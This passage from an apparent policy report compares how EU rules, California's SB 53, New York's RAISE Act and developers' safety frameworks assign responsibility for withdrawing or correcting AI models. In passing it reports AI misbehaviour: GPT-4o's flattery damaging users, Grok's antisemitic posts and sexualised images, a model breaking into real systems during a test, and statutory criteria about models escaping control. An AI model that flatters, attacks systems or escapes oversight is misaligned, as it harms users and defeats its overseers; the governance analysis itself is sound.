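The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. Under *Article 73*, the authority has seven days after a report to take appropriate measures, and the provider must investigate and take corrective action without delay. The authority therefore acts as the kind of forum that Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

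Reporting rules can also delay a correction. Article 73 forbids a provider from altering a system during its investigation in a way that could hide the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. The rule protects evidence and does not clearly forbid a rollback to stop harm, but a cautious lawyer might tell the engineers to wait. A company can avoid the problem by saving a copy of each version and its records before anything goes wrong, so that staff can roll back at once.

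Under the draft guidance, the provider's duties would pass to the deployer if the provider failed to answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). This rule is useful where a duty is shared, because it sets a time after which the deployer can no longer assume that someone else is dealing with the incident.

### The European code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission appointed the drafters, who assumed that the chapter would cover only 5 to 15 companies.

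The code asks each company to assign four responsibilities:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives who run research or products own the risks and manage the response to serious incidents.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work.
- Internal audit, with outside help where appropriate, checks that the arrangements are adequate.

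This is close to the three lines of defence, with the board committee above them. Of the documents compared here, it is the most definite about who should be responsible for a correction. It names the executives who run the business, who can delegate narrower duties to managers of particular products.

These executives have the authority to act quickly, but they also have the most to lose from stopping a popular product. Carrie Tolstedt was in the same position at Wells Fargo. The code partly guards against this by barring the monitoring executive from also running research or products. But it does not explicitly authorise this executive to stop a model, which could leave them as powerless as Wells Fargo's chief risk officer was. A company that adopts the code could also give its chief risk officer that authority.

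The code allows a company to go ahead with a model only while its systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again before proceeding. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Setting the criteria before a launch should make a bad result harder to excuse, as Simonson and Staw found with minimum targets.

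The code mostly doesn't cover ordinary faults. A wrong fee would not be a reportable incident, but flattery that seriously damaged a user's mental health could be. A model's break-in to a real company's systems during a security test could also be reportable, because the code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches.

Reports under the code would give the AI Office some of the information that developers left out of their public accounts. A company must provide an incident's start and end dates, the chain of events behind it, the company's response and a root cause analysis, and must update unresolved cases at least every four weeks. The AI Office could use the dates to calculate how long each incident lasted. It might still be unable to separate the detection lag from the decision lag, however, unless the form also required the dates of the first internal warning and of the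 decision to act.

A regulator also needs enough staff to read the reports and question the companies. The code's drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including by ordering recalls, from 2 August 2026.

### California and New York

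California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law omits two requirements that were in SB 1047, a stricter bill the governor had vetoed a year earlier. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down completely, and to make senior staff responsible for carrying out their safety plans.

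California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to publish their safety plans and a report on each new model. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* adds that these plans must cover governance practices, and that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles, including accountability, and found that it met them only partially or vaguely. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes disclosure as a way to gather evidence for later rules without halting the technology's development. Both assessments are fair, but disclosure will not produce much evidence about correction unless companies must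 report how long their corrections take.

SB 53 is most useful to employees whose warnings are not acted on. It requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If Commonwealth Bank had had such a rule for ordinary faults, the analyst who found the two unreported deposits would have received monthly updates showing that the matter was still unresolved.

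New York's RAISE Act resembles the Californian law. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The act's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year.

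The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's antisemitic posts would have fallen far below this threshold.

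Companies must describe how they will respond to critical safety incidents and how their internal governance will ensure they follow their plans. A company could meet this requirement by naming an owner, a committee or both. Large developers must also comply with whatever they publish, and must not make materially false statements about their compliance. If a developer's plan gave one executive the final decision on withdrawing a dangerous model, the state could ask whether that executive had made the decision. Companies therefore have a legal reason to follow their plans, but also a reason to keep them vague.

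An office within New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. The department already supervises banks, so it could ask AI developers which executive is responsible for a particular risk, as Britain's PRA does. Outsiders will learn less, because the incident reports are exempt from public disclosure. The office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2028.

### The government withdraws two models

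All these laws leave the first decision to the company, but on 12 June 2026 the US government made it instead, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) nevertheless calls the result a licensing system in practice.

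A government can review a model with the authority to stop its use, and it does not depend on the product's sales. However, it usually learns of a fault later than the company does, has political interests of its own, and may be slow to explain its decisions. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information. Businesses that build on these models therefore have little way to predict another withdrawal.

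The episode is poor evidence on how to correct ordinary misbehaviour, because export controls are a national security tool and ill-suited to fixing a chatbot's wrong answers. It matters more as a warning to deployers, since a company that could not switch to another model or to human staff would have had to do without its AI system for almost three weeks.

### What developers' own policies provide

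Several developers had published safety policies before any law required them. The policies differ in who has the final say. Companies revise them often, and the versions in the table date from 2025.

| Policy | Who reviews | Who decides | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Mixture |
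| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | Internal teams, with advice from outside experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Mixture, with two owners |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Safety and compliance councils | The appropriate council | Committee |
| xAI's Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Not specified | Risk owners for particular dangers; not specified for a shutdown | Single owners, in part |

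At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether safeguards are sufficient, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. This arrangement avoids giving every reviewer a veto and makes clear who must answer for a launch. Its value depends on whether the chief executive examines the advice more closely than Jamie Dimon examined what he was told at JPMorgan.

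At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models, oversees the policy and receives reports that the company has broken it. The policy also lets complaints about the officer go to the board, which is a sensible protection against an officer nobody can challenge. In October 2024 the company announced that Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and its chief science officer, would take the post. A senior scientist understands the models well, but someone who also leads research is less independent of the decision to build them. The two final decision-makers could also disagree, or each could leave a matter to the other. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited this change in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

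Once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, Google DeepMind releases it widely only if the appropriate governance committee finds the safety case adequate. A committee is well suited to this decision because a launch can wait for its next meeting. The company's framework is much less specific about who would order a rollback, which often can't wait that long.

xAI's framework assigns people to reduce particular dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. It also provides for a temporary full shutdown if leaving a system running would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. Four months after publishing it, the company left Grok's image editing on despite the sexualised images. This did not necessarily break the framework, because the shutdown provision covers catastrophic events. A company can therefore have a shutdown rule and still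 have no public rule for the faults its users are most likely to meet.

The other policies have the same gap. OpenAI's framework concerns "severe" harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the decision to launch the flattering version of GPT-4o depended on other procedures. Developers have engineers on call for ordinary faults, but they rarely publish who can order a rollback or how quickly.

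Published policies show what a company has promised, but its staff may not follow them. At JPMorgan, for example, nobody enforced the conditions of the risk model's approval. An outside auditor could test a developer's policy, much like the shutdown drill for deployers, by choosing several past faults and checking who made each decision, when, and whether the policy authorised them to make it. The EU code and New York's law both encourage outside assessment, but neither specifically requires this test.

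### Proposals for a correction procedure

The policies concentrate on launches, but O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote about what happens afterwards. They proposed a clear owner and a cycle of preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. Preparation includes building dedicated teams, writing response plans and agreeing with customers that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model. A shutdown could still damage customers' products, but the agreement would give customers a reason to prepare a substitute and give the developer one less reason to hesitate to withdraw the model.

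They also wanted developers, standards bodies and regulators to agree on an industry-wide approach. This could make a developer less afraid of losing customers by withdrawing a model, but companies that use the same tests and thresholds will tend to miss the same faults.

Schuett's application of the three lines of defence has had more visible influence, or at least the EU code divides responsibilities in much the same way. The evaluation organisation METR has since written a sample policy for an imaginary developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code and includes a part on defining responsibilities. Nobody has shown that the scheme reduces risk, but these documents may soon allow researchers to compare AI companies that follow it closely with companies that don't.

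Schuett's later paper, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), argues for the third line in particular. Internal auditors who report to the board could find safety procedures that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive complaints from whistleblowers. Schuett concedes that auditors add friction, that senior managers can capture them and that they may lack the skill to recognise a bad procedure. Commonwealth Bank's experience supports both the argument and the reservations. Its auditors found that the collateral system had no owner, but the repair still took more than two years.

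Auditors therefore seem better suited to checking whether corrections happen than to ordering them. They could regularly report to the board how long each known fault has gone uncorrected, who is responsible for correcting it and whether that person has the authority to stop the system. A developer or deployer could introduce these reports before the European rules apply.
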